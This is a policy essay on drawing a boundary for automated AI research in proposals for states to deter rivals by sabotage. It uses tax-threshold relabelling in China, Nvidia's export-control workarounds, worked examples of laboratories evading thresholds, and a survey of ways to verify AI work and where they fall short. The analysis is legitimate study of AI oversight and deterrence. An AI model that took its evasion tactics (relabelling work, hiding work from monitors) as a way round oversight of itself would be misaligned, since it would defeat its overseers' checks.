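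The ordinary way to multiply two n × n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81 operations, and by 2024 mathematicians had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Maier (2026) describes the later results in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. On 2 October OpenAI released a proof that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is possible. Later that month, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) showed in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* that the ingredients of this proof could not give a lower exponent. On 24 November OpenAI proved that no method can have an exponent below 9/4.

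The laboratory therefore cannot have found a better exponent. This hardly matters for training, because the methods with the best exponents are useless in practice. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, turned OpenAI's October proof into an explicit algorithm and called it "galactic", meaning that its constants are enormous. If the new method takes C × n^(9/4) steps and the ordinary one takes n³, the new one is faster only when:

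n > C^(4/3)

If C were a million, n would have to exceed 100 million. A single matrix of that size would have 10¹⁶ entries, about 20,000 times the number of weights in Reflection AI's Beam.

What would help is a method with less overhead at the sizes that training uses. It would be less famous than OpenAI's theorem and worth much more to a developer. Suppose it makes matrix multiplication 25% faster on existing chips, and that this operation takes up 60% of training time. By Amdahl's law:

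speed-up = 1/(0.4 + 0.6/1.25) ≈ 1.14

Training would be about 14% faster, a gain equal to about six weeks of average progress in algorithms. The two-month training run in the earlier ten-month project would end about a week sooner, and experiments might also speed up. These estimates may be too high, because AI chips have circuits designed for the ordinary method of multiplying matrices, and methods like Strassen's add numbers before multiplying them, which makes rounding errors worse.

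A gain of this size would not justify sabotage. If the laboratory publishes the method, it does not create a lead. Within four weeks of OpenAI's October proof, Pass had written one version and Amanov and colleagues another, and all three were public. If the laboratory secretly gives the method to one AI developer, the developer's engineers or agents must still turn it into a kernel for training. That step is infrastructure engineering for a general-purpose model, and is a better place for the boundary than the discovery.

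National laboratories would also be dangerous targets because some of them, such as Los Alamos in the United States, design nuclear weapons. A government might mistake an attack on such a laboratory's computers for an attack on its nuclear forces.

The case becomes harder if, after the discovery, the laboratory's director asks the agents to find the fastest method for the exact matrix sizes and chips that the country's leading AI developer uses. The programme is now doing AI R&D by any definition based on use. The model, the chips, the building and most of the mathematics are the same as before, and a foreign government would need a source inside the laboratory to read the new instruction.

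## What narrow and broad boundaries do in practice

A published boundary gives a rival a reason to reorganise its work. No state has yet announced one for automated AI research, so the best evidence comes from tax and trade rules, which companies have had years to adapt to.

### Chinese firms and the R&D tax threshold

China's InnoCom scheme gives high-technology companies a lower corporate income tax rate. After a 2008 reform, qualifying companies paid 15% instead of 25%. The main condition was R&D intensity, which is R&D spending divided by sales. The minimum was 6% for companies with sales below 50 million yuan (about $7.75 million), 4% for those with sales of up to 200 million yuan, and 3% for larger ones. Qualifying cut the tax on all of a company's profit, so a large company at 2.9% had a strong reason to reach 3%.

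*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) examined the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Companies clustered just above the threshold for their size, with small companies doing so only at 6%, medium-sized ones only at 4%, and large ones only at 3%. As a check, the paper also examined large foreign-owned companies. They showed no such pattern before the reform, when they already paid low taxes, but began to cluster at 3% once the reform had ended their privileges.

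The economists fitted a smooth curve to the companies far from each threshold and used it to estimate how many would have reported each level of R&D without the scheme. They found that in 2011 the scheme raised reported R&D near the threshold by about 10% among small companies, 17% among medium-sized ones and 25% among large ones.

Some of this increase was real research, and some was relabelling. Chinese accounting rules make it possible to roughly separate the two. Companies record R&D as one kind of administrative expense, alongside office salaries, travel and equipment. A company that spends more on research can leave its other administrative costs unchanged, but if it relabels a manager's salary as R&D, those other costs fall by the same amount. Chen and colleagues found that these other costs dropped abruptly at each threshold. Among large companies the drop was 0.8% of sales, about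 a quarter of the R&D needed to qualify. For a company with sales of 300 million yuan, that would be 2.4 million of the required 9 million.

Companies above the threshold also differ from those below it in other ways, so the drop alone does not give the share that companies relabelled. The economists therefore built a model in which each company weighs the tax saving against the costs of real research and of relabelling, and adjusted it until it matched the tax records. The model implies that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported R&D. They acknowledge that the true share could be lower, because some companies may really have moved money into research or begun to count research they had previously overlooked.

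These companies wanted to be inside the boundary, while a laboratory facing sabotage would want to be outside it. Still, a company that can record a manager's salary as research can probably record a researcher's work as maintenance. The laboratory would also have far more at stake than ten percentage points of tax. Chen and colleagues think this sort of relabelling is hard to spot even with a special audit for every applicant, and a foreign government could not audit the laboratory's books.

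They found no sign that companies had understated their sales, which would also have raised the ratio. One reason is that the tax authority holds invoices from a company's business partners. A boundary is therefore harder to evade if it depends on something a third party also records. For an AI developer, that might be chip deliveries or electricity use, but neither shows whether its agents are doing AI research.

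InnoCom had other conditions, such as a minimum share of graduates among the staff, and at least half of the large companies that could have taken part did not. Extra conditions make it harder for companies that want to get in, but each one also gives a company that wants to stay out another way to do so, as happened with American controls on chip exports.

### Nvidia's chips for China

The United States told Nvidia and its competitor AMD in late August 2022 to limit exports of certain chips, and published a general rule on 7 October, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). As SemiAnalysis describes it, the rule covered a chip only if it passed two limits at once:

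- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.
- Its processing score was 4,800 or more. The score multiplies the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

Nvidia had expected about $400 million in sales to China that quarter, according to Fortune (2023). Within months it was offering altered chips that fell below the first limit. The A800, the Chinese version of its A100 chip, exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, and HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* reported that its other specifications were virtually unchanged. Nvidia then made the H800, a version of the newer H100 with roughly half the transfer rate, according to an industry source quoted by Fudzilla.

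None of this was secret or illegal. An Nvidia spokesperson said that the A800 "always meets the U.S. government's clear test", as quoted in AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*. SemiAnalysis judged that the altered chips performed nearly identically to the originals in actual AI work and estimated that Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export control agency, also concluded that such chips could train AI models nearly as well. On 17 October 2023, just over a year after the first rule, it issued a new one that ignored the transfer rate, as CSET explains. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its processing score was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if it also packed enough processing power into each square millimetre. Six days later the government told Nvidia that the controls already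 applied to the A800 and H800 (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'*, 2023), although BIS had said they would start the following month.

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could lower whichever figure mattered less to its customers. A whole-process test has the same weakness. A programme meets it only when every covered activity runs without people, so a laboratory could keep people in charge of whichever activity slowed it down least. The 2023 rule was more like an any-part test, because meeting either condition was enough for a chip to be covered.

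If BIS had broadened the rule only by lowering the limit to 1,600, it would have caught discontinued data-centre chips and gaming chips, which it did not want to control. So it added the measure of density and asked whether the maker had "designed or marketed" the chip for data centres. Even so, sellers needed an expedited licence to export the most powerful gaming chips, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, to China.

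*All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023), by the research firm Rhodium Group, summed up the message to chip designers as "The rules will catch up." Nvidia still produced another chip for China, the H20. The Fab's *The October 2023 Reload* presents it as part of a cycle of workarounds and new rules.

The United States later loosened the limits. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The rule that followed in January (Federal Register, 2026) allows case-by-case review of chips with a processing score below 21,000, more than four times the 2022 limit.

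This time the Chinese government held up the trade by not approving large-scale imports, which left about 600,000 H200s sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, but on 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

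Chinese companies could also rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. CSET noted this gap in its analysis of the 2023 rule and expected the government to address it within about a year. The government did not issue a rule on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies until 16 November 2026, and the rule takes effect 90 days later, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026).

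These controls had advantages that a deterrence trigger would lack. They depended largely on figures that engineers can measure, and one government could amend them whenever it liked. That government still took a year to deal with the altered chips and three years to deal with renting. A recursion lasting only months could end before a government noticed that it had drawn the boundary in the wrong place.

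### Moving work across the boundary

A laboratory might do something similar, as in this invented example. It has 600 units of work inside the boundary, 200 for generating training data and 400 for experiments on model design. AI systems do all the data generation and 370 units of the experiments, a total of 570 units, or 95%. Another state has threatened to act when the automated share reaches 95%.

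The laboratory could hand its data generation to a contractor. AI systems would still do the work and the laboratory would still train on the results, but its own count would fall to 370 of 400, or 92.5%. If the boundary also covers chip design, the laboratory could instead add 100 units of chip design done by people, which would bring the count to 570 of 700, or 81%. In either case, people would take over no work from AI systems, and the feedback loop would run as fast as before.

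Adding human work lowers the automated share much more efficiently than moving automated work out. If the laboratory had automated 582 of its 600 units, or 97%, it would have to move 241 automated units to a contractor to get below 95%, because each one it moves reduces both the automated work and the total. Adding 13 units of human chip design would also get it below 95%.

The table shows how the original laboratory fares under three tests. Data generation and model experiments count as separate activities.

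| What the laboratory does | Whole-process test | 95% threshold | Any-part test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not met, because people run 30 experiments | Met, at 95% | Met by data generation |
| Moves data generation to a contractor | Not met | Not met, at 92.5% | Not met, unless the contractor's work counts |
| Adds human chip design | Not met | Not met, at 81% | Still met by data generation |

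If AI systems took over the last 30 experiments, the laboratory would meet the whole-process test. Using a contractor would not help it avoid the threshold, since the remaining 400 units would all be automated, but including human chip design would. So a broad definition can help an evader under a whole-process or share-based test. Extra human work makes no difference under an any-part test, where an evader benefits from a narrow definition that leaves out data generation or ignores contractors. Token human approval of the agents' results might help the laboratory under any of the three tests.

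The choice of unit can matter as much as the list of activities. If the state counted working hours instead of completed work, the laboratory would seem less automated as its AI systems got faster. If they took a tenth as long as people to complete each unit, the 570 automated units would count as 57 and the 30 human ones as 30, so the automated share would be only 66%. If they were 100 times as fast as people, the speed that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, the share would fall to 16%.

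Export officials have addressed some attempts to avoid controls by splitting up hardware or companies. They count the chips on a circuit board together, so a manufacturer cannot replace one restricted chip with several weaker ones on the same board. Since 2023 they have also checked where a buyer's parent company is headquartered, so a Chinese company cannot simply buy through a foreign subsidiary. But Chinese companies could still rent the chips because somebody else owned them, much as the contractor in the example owns the automated data generation.

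Scher and colleagues' wording for projects split between countries would formally close this gap, but a state acting alone would still have to find the contractor.

### How many people a boundary covers

A government worried about contractors and relabelling might respond by covering more activities. Scher and colleagues estimated the size of several groups in 2025 to judge whether inspectors could keep track of people able to do restricted research. Their figures also give a sense of how many more people each wider boundary would affect, although the matching of groups to boundaries in this table is not theirs.

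| Boundary | Group it would reach | Approximate number | Multiple of the first group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on frontier models | Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | 1 |
| AI research in general | People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 | 14 |
| AI research and hardware | Employees of the main hardware companies | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| All software development | Professional software developers | 47,000,000 | 9,400 |

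The estimates are rough. Scher and colleagues got the first by adding up the contributors named for six models or model families, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. The total was 2,708, which they raised to 5,000 because companies such as Anthropic and xAI do not publish such lists. For hardware, they added up the staff of ten companies and got 896,000. More than half of those people work for Samsung and Huawei, which also make phones and many other products.

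Scher and colleagues think that frontier AI development depends on only hundreds of people, and that there may be only a few thousand crucial hardware researchers. A boundary defined by what people do could therefore cover far fewer people than one defined by where they work. But a foreign government can more easily find out who works for Samsung than which of those employees design AI chips.

Headcounts will become less useful as AI systems take over the research, since five people might supervise thousands of agents. The larger figures still indicate how many people could accidentally trigger a threat with a broad boundary. If an any-part test covered ordinary software, any of 47 million developers could trigger it by leaving a coding agent to finish a program.

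Scher and colleagues hope to keep their research restrictions narrow enough to do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that the restrictions may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". This seems sensible, because going from frontier staff to conference attendees multiplies the number of people by 14, while going from attendees to all developers multiplies it by about 670.

A narrow boundary also allows closer checks. Chinese officials had to examine only the companies that applied to InnoCom. With a tax credit open to every company, they would have had much less attention to give each one. Chen and colleagues calculate that where relabelling is common, a scheme like InnoCom may therefore encourage real research at a lower cost than a general credit.

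### Alarms that are usually wrong

In another invented example, a thousand organisations in a rival state meet a broad definition of automated AI research, including all three that are running the feedback loop the threatening state fears. Only 0.3% of the alarms under this definition are correct. A narrower definition flags six organisations, two of which are running the loop, so a third of its alarms are correct, but it misses one case.

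| | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations flagged | 1,000 | 6 |
| Feared loops caught | 3 | 2 |
| Feared loops missed | 0 | 1 |
| False alarms | 997 | 4 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 0.3% | 33% |

All thousand organisations meet the broad definition, so better intelligence about which ones meet it would not help the state find the three it cares about. The state had wanted the definition to identify those three, but it would need separate evidence to do so.

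Checking every alarm would be slow even with the rival's cooperation. MIRI's draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites) a year in each country. At that rate, inspectors would need 50 years to visit all thousand organisations once, but only a few months to visit the six.

### Why a broad threat is hard to believe

Breadth weakens the incentive to choose a safer method, which Hendrycks and Khoja want a threat to create, and a simple calculation shows how. Let q be the chance that an organisation suffers sabotage if it runs the feared loop, and r the chance if it does only ordinary work. If L is its loss from sabotage and G its gain from running the loop, the threat deters it when:

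(q − r) × L > G

Deterrence depends only on the difference between q and r, because sabotage that would happen anyway gives nobody a reason to hold back. In the example, q and r would both be 100% if a state attacked all thousand organisations, and both 1% if it attacked ten at random. The difference is zero in each case, so the threat deters nobody, however much damage the sabotage would do.

Suppose that the state uses the narrow definition and acts on all six alarms. It then attacks two of the three organisations running the loop but only four of the other 997 (0.4%), a difference of about 66 percentage points. If an organisation would lose 100 from sabotage and gain 20 from the loop, the threat is more than strong enough to deter it, since running the loop adds an expected loss of about 66. However, an organisation that knows it is the one outside the boundary has a q of zero, which is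 what a rival hopes to achieve by relabelling.

If a thousand organisations were past the threshold, a government would probably attack none of them, and its rival would notice. If the United States threatened to act against any automated programming in China, Chinese companies would already be past the threshold on the day of the announcement, and so would American ones. Each week without a response would be evidence that the United States would not carry out its threat. If a real recursion then began and the United States repeated its warning, China would have a long record of American inaction to weigh against it.

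The threatening government could instead announce a broad boundary and privately decide to act only in the worst cases. That would leave it free to choose when to act, and its rival could not plan around a line it had not seen. But the rival would try to guess the real line. If it guessed correctly, only the narrower, unpublished boundary would deter it. A wrong guess might lead it to cross that boundary by accident, or to give up research that nobody had meant to stop.

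A state whose threat covers ordinary business is also demanding more than another government is likely to give up. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has met this objection in the United States, where critics say it would outlaw AI systems already in use. Daniel Castro of ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, said it would sacrifice medical and scientific progress because of predictions about what AI might become, and argued that China would carry on regardless. The argument about China applies to a law that binds only Americans, but the argument about lost progress would be just as persuasive to a Chinese or American leader whose hospitals and software companies had to stop using AI agents to satisfy a foreign power.

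### When missing one case is worse

Scher and colleagues believe that a superintelligence built anywhere could destroy humanity. This supports a broad boundary, because a single missed project could then be worse than any number of unnecessary inspections. They likewise propose a low cap on training runs, because nobody knows how large a run has to be before it becomes dangerous, and setting the cap too high could be disastrous. They also warn that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might develop a different kind of AI without attracting attention. A narrow boundary drawn around the leading companies would not cover them.

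How far this argument goes depends on what a false alarm costs. Let F be the cost of one false alarm and M the cost of missing one feared loop. In the example, the broad definition costs 997F, and the narrow one costs 4F + M. The broad definition is therefore better only when:

M > 993F

If an alarm leads only to questions, this condition is easy to meet. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a government that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. Almost a thousand unnecessary exchanges would be tiresome, but they would do very little harm compared with an uncontrolled recursion. The draft allows force only as a last resort and, except in emergencies, requires members to try measures such as sanctions first.

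Sabotage is different because a false alarm can cause a catastrophe. If each mistaken attack on a nuclear-armed rival had a one in 1,000 chance of starting a war, independently of the others, 997 attacks would have a 63% chance of starting at least one. Even 50 attacks would carry a risk of about 5%, compared with 0.4% for the four mistakes under the narrow definition. The true risk per attack is unknown, and it would presumably be lower for corrupting a training run than for a missile strike. But a state still has to count mistaken attacks, as well as the missed recursion, as a possible cause of disaster.

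The comparison also unduly favours the narrow definition because it assumes that no organisation adapts. If one of the two organisations that the narrow definition catches moved its data generation to a contractor, it would fall outside the definition, which would then miss two loops instead of one. The broad definition would then be better whenever M was more than about 497 times F, half the previous figure. A government might well accept 497 unnecessary inquiries to avoid missing one loop. But if false alarms led to sabotage instead of inquiries, 497 of them would carry a 39% risk of war under the earlier assumption.

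## Ways to settle hard cases

A state could attach different consequences to different kinds of work, because an unwarranted question does far less harm than unwarranted sabotage. It could also count chips instead of classifying research, refer doubtful cases to a joint body, or deliberately leave the boundary vague.

### A core list with outer tiers

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to signal which situations would bring more severe sabotage. A tiered definition would apply that idea to kinds of research, with questions in place of sabotage for everything outside a short core. An invented version might look like this:

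- Core: AI systems, without people, choose and run experiments on how to design or train general-purpose models. The state would respond, if necessary with sabotage.
- Outer tier: AI systems generate training data for general-purpose models, make private improvements that materially speed up training, design chips for large data centres, or do alignment training on frontier models. The state would ask for an explanation.
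- Outside both: AI systems improve tools that everyone can buy, do alignment research on small models, or work on other sciences. The state would do nothing.

In the earlier example, a broad definition covered a thousand organisations and a narrow one covered six. If the narrow definition became the core and the broad one the outer tier, only six organisations would be at risk of being sabotaged, and the other 994 would face questions. The organisation running the dangerous project that the narrow definition missed would at least have to explain that project.

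The two tiers need different evidence. Weak signs, such as job advertisements or a sudden run of new models, are enough to justify a question. Before sabotaging anything, a state would have to know what the agents were working on, which would take an insider, stolen records or inspectors. Tiers therefore make most of the boundary easier to apply, but not the part used to justify sabotage, which could start a war.

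A laboratory would also have a reason to pass off core work as outer work, because outer work would draw a letter instead of an attack. It could, for example, describe experiments on training methods as quality checks on data. A rival that automated everything in the outer tier could also produce its next model much sooner, even though people still chose the core experiments. The state could partly guard against both problems by treating a false answer, or the automation of several outer activities at once, as grounds for a stronger response.

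Asking a question can also reveal intelligence. If the United States asked about a particular data pipeline in Hangzhou, China would learn that somebody had told the Americans about it. A government would probably not ask its best-informed questions, which are the ones most likely to uncover a dangerous project.

### Counting chips instead of research

A state could avoid having to decide what counts as research by counting all AI work above a given amount of computing power, or inside listed facilities, whatever the owner calls it. Arms control has long used numerical limits. For instance, a 1974 treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which left little room for disputes over wording.

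In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A training run on 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the level at which monitoring begins, and two years to reach the cap. Members are to assume that unauthorised development beyond the draft's limits aims at superintelligence, so inspectors don't have to prove what the work was for and a developer gains nothing by renaming it.

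The limits on training would not stop automated research, however, because much of that research consists of running a finished model. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so inspectors could install cables that are too slow for training but fast enough to run a model. This is one reason Scher and colleagues find it much easier to check for new training than for dangerous uses of an existing model. But a model running on those chips could still read results, write code and plan experiments, and it could run small experiments elsewhere. For example, the training in Anthropic's August alignment study took about 800 chip-hours, equivalent to 50 hours on 16 chips.

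A chip count meant to cover automated research would have to include chips that run models as well as chips that train them. It would then also include chips that run chatbots, unless inspectors could tell chatbot use from research.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a study from the research organisation RAND, examine how inspectors might do that for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They divide the problem in two. Inspectors must confirm that the declared uses of chips are what the owner says they are, and that there are no undeclared uses, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. The study describes six largely independent sources of evidence:

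- security features inside the chips, which could record traces of what they do;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors such as power meters, whose readings should match the declared work;
- whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence agencies.

In principle, the technical methods could distinguish research agents from a chatbot by identifying which model, data and code a data centre had used. But many of the devices do not exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect that owners could get round the methods until engineers solve a long list of problems. Whistleblowers and interviews are available now, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Automation makes them less useful, because a project that five people supervise has far fewer potential whistleblowers than one that employs five hundred.

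A hostile government acting alone would have to rely mostly on its intelligence agencies, with help from satellite images. Those agencies can probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, but Scher and colleagues are unsure about 1,000 and think detection may become quite difficult below 100. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a threshold of 10,000 H100s would have to drop to about 1,100 within two years to cover the same capability, which is close to the size at which detection becomes doubtful.

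David Abecassis nevertheless prefers physical thresholds. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he suggests basing deterrence on advanced chip factories or on the concentration of computing power in data centres, because a foreign government could monitor those. He wants to stop advanced AI development well before AI can automate research, and accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. It is already late to make such a threat, because Reflection AI used about 10,500 Nvidia chips for Beam's reinforcement learning alone, and ordinary commercial projects would breach a threshold of 10,000 chips from the first day.

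Baker and colleagues warn that even if inspectors can prove that a developer followed a technical rule, somebody still has to show that the rule serves its purpose. This applies to any stand-in measure. For example, a laboratory could stay under a chip limit for years while its agents got more work out of each chip.

### A joint body that rules on cases

The draft treaty gives doubtful cases to a Research Controls division with a representative from every member. The division would sort restricted research into prohibited work and controlled work, which could continue under monitoring. Researchers could ask the division where the boundary lies, and it could revise the categories as AI changed.

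If delay posed a security risk, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the boundary at once. The change would lapse after 30 days unless approved by the Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. By comparison, the American government, which needed no one else's agreement, took a year to close the gap that Nvidia's altered chips had exposed.

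The division would need detailed knowledge of the work to rule on a case. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers, checking where they are employed, and placing auditors from both the United States and China inside selected organisations, including ones whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research. In the case of the national laboratory whose director tells its agents to switch from mathematics to speeding up AI training, such an auditor could settle the question by reading the agents' instructions.

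This access would give companies a strong reason not to ask whether a new training method is allowed. A company that asks must describe the method, and the draft requires the technical body to pass everything relevant to compliance to both Washington and Beijing. The company would in effect be handing its discovery to a rival government, though a state that fears a runaway lead might welcome that.

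Rivals who threaten each other would probably accept the division's rulings only when a ruling does them little harm. The Executive Council decides by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. A short-notice inspection of a suspected site needs the Council's approval, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own laboratories. Under the draft's wording, it appears that neither could be found to have broken the treaty without its own consent. The arrangement could settle disputes about other countries, and honest disagreements between the two, but not a serious accusation by one against the other.

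Scher and colleagues seem to accept this. They chose short deadlines in the hope that states would wait for a ruling before acting, but they concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. The Council would review an attack afterwards. Members promise not to retaliate against an attack that is measured and necessary, but a nuclear-armed government that had just lost a data centre might not keep that promise.

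A joint body would be more useful for approving work in advance. If American and Chinese experts had agreed in March that a project was harmless, neither government could easily call it an intelligence recursion in June. Even without a treaty, a joint panel could give non-binding opinions like this. But the panel would have to specify in each opinion what the agents may work on, and somebody would have to check that they did nothing else.

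### Leaving the boundary vague

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need a precise boundary. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Laws also constrain people with deliberately loose words such as "reasonable". They write that tax law, one of the few fields that avoids such words, is particularly fragile.

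A threat against "AGI" would be too vague to guide anyone, whereas an intelligence recursion would clearly justify disruption. States could start with a loose boundary like this and clarify it through continuing talks. If the talks failed, early, limited sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far.

The comparison with law is weaker than it looks. Chinese companies' behaviour around the R&D tax thresholds supports the claim that people exploit precise rules, but tax law also has loose standards, such as Britain's test of what a competent professional could readily work out. The word "reasonable" guides behaviour largely because courts have applied it to a great many cases and published their reasons, but no court would rule on sabotage between the United States and China.

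The military examples have a different weakness, because they involve acts that are obvious when they happen, while a government may not know whether forbidden automated research has taken place at all. If a cyberattack blacks out a city, the only doubt is whether it was bad enough to bring a nuclear response. In Abecassis's similar description of American policy on Taiwan, Washington is ambiguous about what it would do, but the implicit red line is a large-scale Chinese attack, which nobody could miss.

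Wildeford and Delaney make a similar objection in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They argue that AI development has no moment as unmistakable as a nuclear launch, so a country can advance by "salami slicing", taking steps that are each too small to justify an attack. They also doubt that a rival could see enough of the work to judge how threatening it is.

Abecassis sets three conditions for a red line. The rival must be unable to do the unwanted thing without crossing the line, the threatening state must be able to monitor the line, and both must be able to understand it. He thinks automated research fails as a red line because AI's contribution to research grows smoothly and the final stage may leave too little time to react. He also finds the proposal circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they cannot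 tell when the threat applies.

A state could begin with a vague threat based on what its spies can see and demand inspections later. It would not need full knowledge of its rival's AI research at the start, but it would still need to know enough to carry out the threat when its rival tested it.

A vague threshold can make a laboratory stop earlier than a clear one would, but it risks sabotage along the way. Suppose a laboratory has automated 80% of its core research. Each further percentage point is worth 6 to it, and sabotage would mean a loss of 100. If the laboratory knows the threshold is 95%, it stops just short and avoids sabotage. Now suppose it knows only that the threshold lies between 80% and 100%, with every point equally likely, and that crossing it triggers sabotage at once. Automating one more point carries a 1 in 20 chance of sabotage. The expected loss is 5, less than the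 gain of 6, so the laboratory goes ahead. If nothing happens, the risk is 1 in 19 for the next point and keeps rising with each one. The laboratory stops at 84%, because another point would carry a 1 in 16 chance of sabotage, an expected loss of 6.25.

The vague threat stops the laboratory 11 points earlier than the precise one, but it also creates a one in five chance of sabotage before then, which neither side wanted. The result depends on the state acting as soon as the laboratory crosses the line. If the state hesitates, salami slicing succeeds, because the laboratory will take each step that draws no response as a sign that there is no line.

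Governments might well hesitate to enforce a threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that the threshold for superintelligence is much less clear than the one for a nuclear bomb, and that leaders would be tempted to pretend nothing was happening. This is easier for a government that has never said where the threshold is, because it can always claim that its rival has not reached it.

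Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND worry more about a government that acts too soon. In a passage that Mazarr quotes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, they predicted that each side would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia", because neither could tell when the critical moment had come. They feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. Their reply is fair about the race, but a vague threat adds another danger, because a laboratory can cross the line without knowing it.

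The later exchange has narrowed the disagreement a little. Delaney's December 2025 review, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, still calls automated AI research a "fuzzy and continuous" red line, but it also lists two counterarguments without endorsing them. One is that Russia does not know exactly what one of its jets would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, yet this uncertainty probably makes Russia more careful. The other is that gradual escalation can show a rival where the line is.

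Mazarr would instead give up the threat of sabotage. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, with no obvious threshold for an attack, and proposes that the United States and China promise not to sabotage each other's programmes. Each would watch the other closely, keep up in AI and make its own society harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience. These strategies avoid most of the boundary problem, because a government that does not plan to attack can accept a rough idea of what its rival is doing. But they assume that neither side will gain a decisive lead, which has become a riskier assumption as more of AI development has been automated.

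### Five cases under four methods

The table gives judgements about how each of the four methods would probably work in five cases. It assumes that the tiers are those above, the chip count covers all AI work at sites with more than 10,000 H100s, and the joint body applies the rules of the draft treaty.

| Case | Tiers | Chip count | Joint body | Vague threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves a chip-design tool sold to everyone | No action | Probably below the limit | Might restrict it as a tool for designing AI chips | Probably no action |
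| AI writes a batch of training data for a general-purpose model | Questions | Above the limit only if a large site writes the data or trains on it | Would allow it if the method is on the approved list | Unclear |
| AI finds a private bug fix that doubles training speed | Questions, if anyone notices | Makes no difference | Unclear | Depends on whether the rival sees the speed-up |
| AI agents do alignment research on small models | No action | Probably below the limit | Would probably allow it, perhaps with monitoring | Probably no action |
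| Thousands of agents on a frontier model do mathematics | No action | Above the limit at a large site | Would allow it | Might look like a recursion |

The tiers and the chip count differ most on the mathematics and the bug fix. The mathematics may need a great many chips but does little for the next model, while the bug fix needs no extra chips and halves the next model's training time. A cap on operations would also miss the fix, because the training run still performs the same number of operations. The joint body would struggle with the fix for the same reason. Article VIII restricts training methods that dramatically reduce the computing resources a model needs, and the fix halves the chip time without changing the amount of arithmetic.

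The tiers and the joint body treat the chip-design tool differently because they serve different aims. The draft treaty restricts better AI chips to protect its cap on training, while the tiers are meant to detect a rival's sudden lead. More evidence about the tool would not settle this difference, because the two governments would first have to agree on what they were trying to prevent.

The disagreement over training data is mainly about timing. Under the tiers, questions arise when agents write the data, whereas the chip count may show nothing until a large site trains on it. The joint body would ask whether the method was new, because the draft's definitions include data generation among the methods used to create frontier models, and monitored training runs may use only approved methods. A developer could therefore produce any amount of data by an approved method, though doing so would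 still raise questions under the tiers.

None of the methods would treat the alignment project as a reason for sabotage, but only because the models are small. If the same agents trained a frontier model at a large site, the project would prompt questions under the tiers and be included in the chip count, and the joint body might prohibit it if it made the model much more capable.

If a threat is vague, the outcome depends on what the other government happens to see. A nervous government might mistake the mathematics for AI research and attack, but never learn about the bug fix.

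Governments could combine these methods, using chip counts to choose which sites to watch and tiers to decide how seriously to take the work there. A joint panel could rule on projects that developers submit in advance. Each state could then be as clear as possible about which activities it would respond to, while staying vague about how. Most of this requires inspectors or auditors inside the rival's laboratories. A state without them would have to rely on chip counts and spies, and would need a well-placed source to learn of the bug fix.
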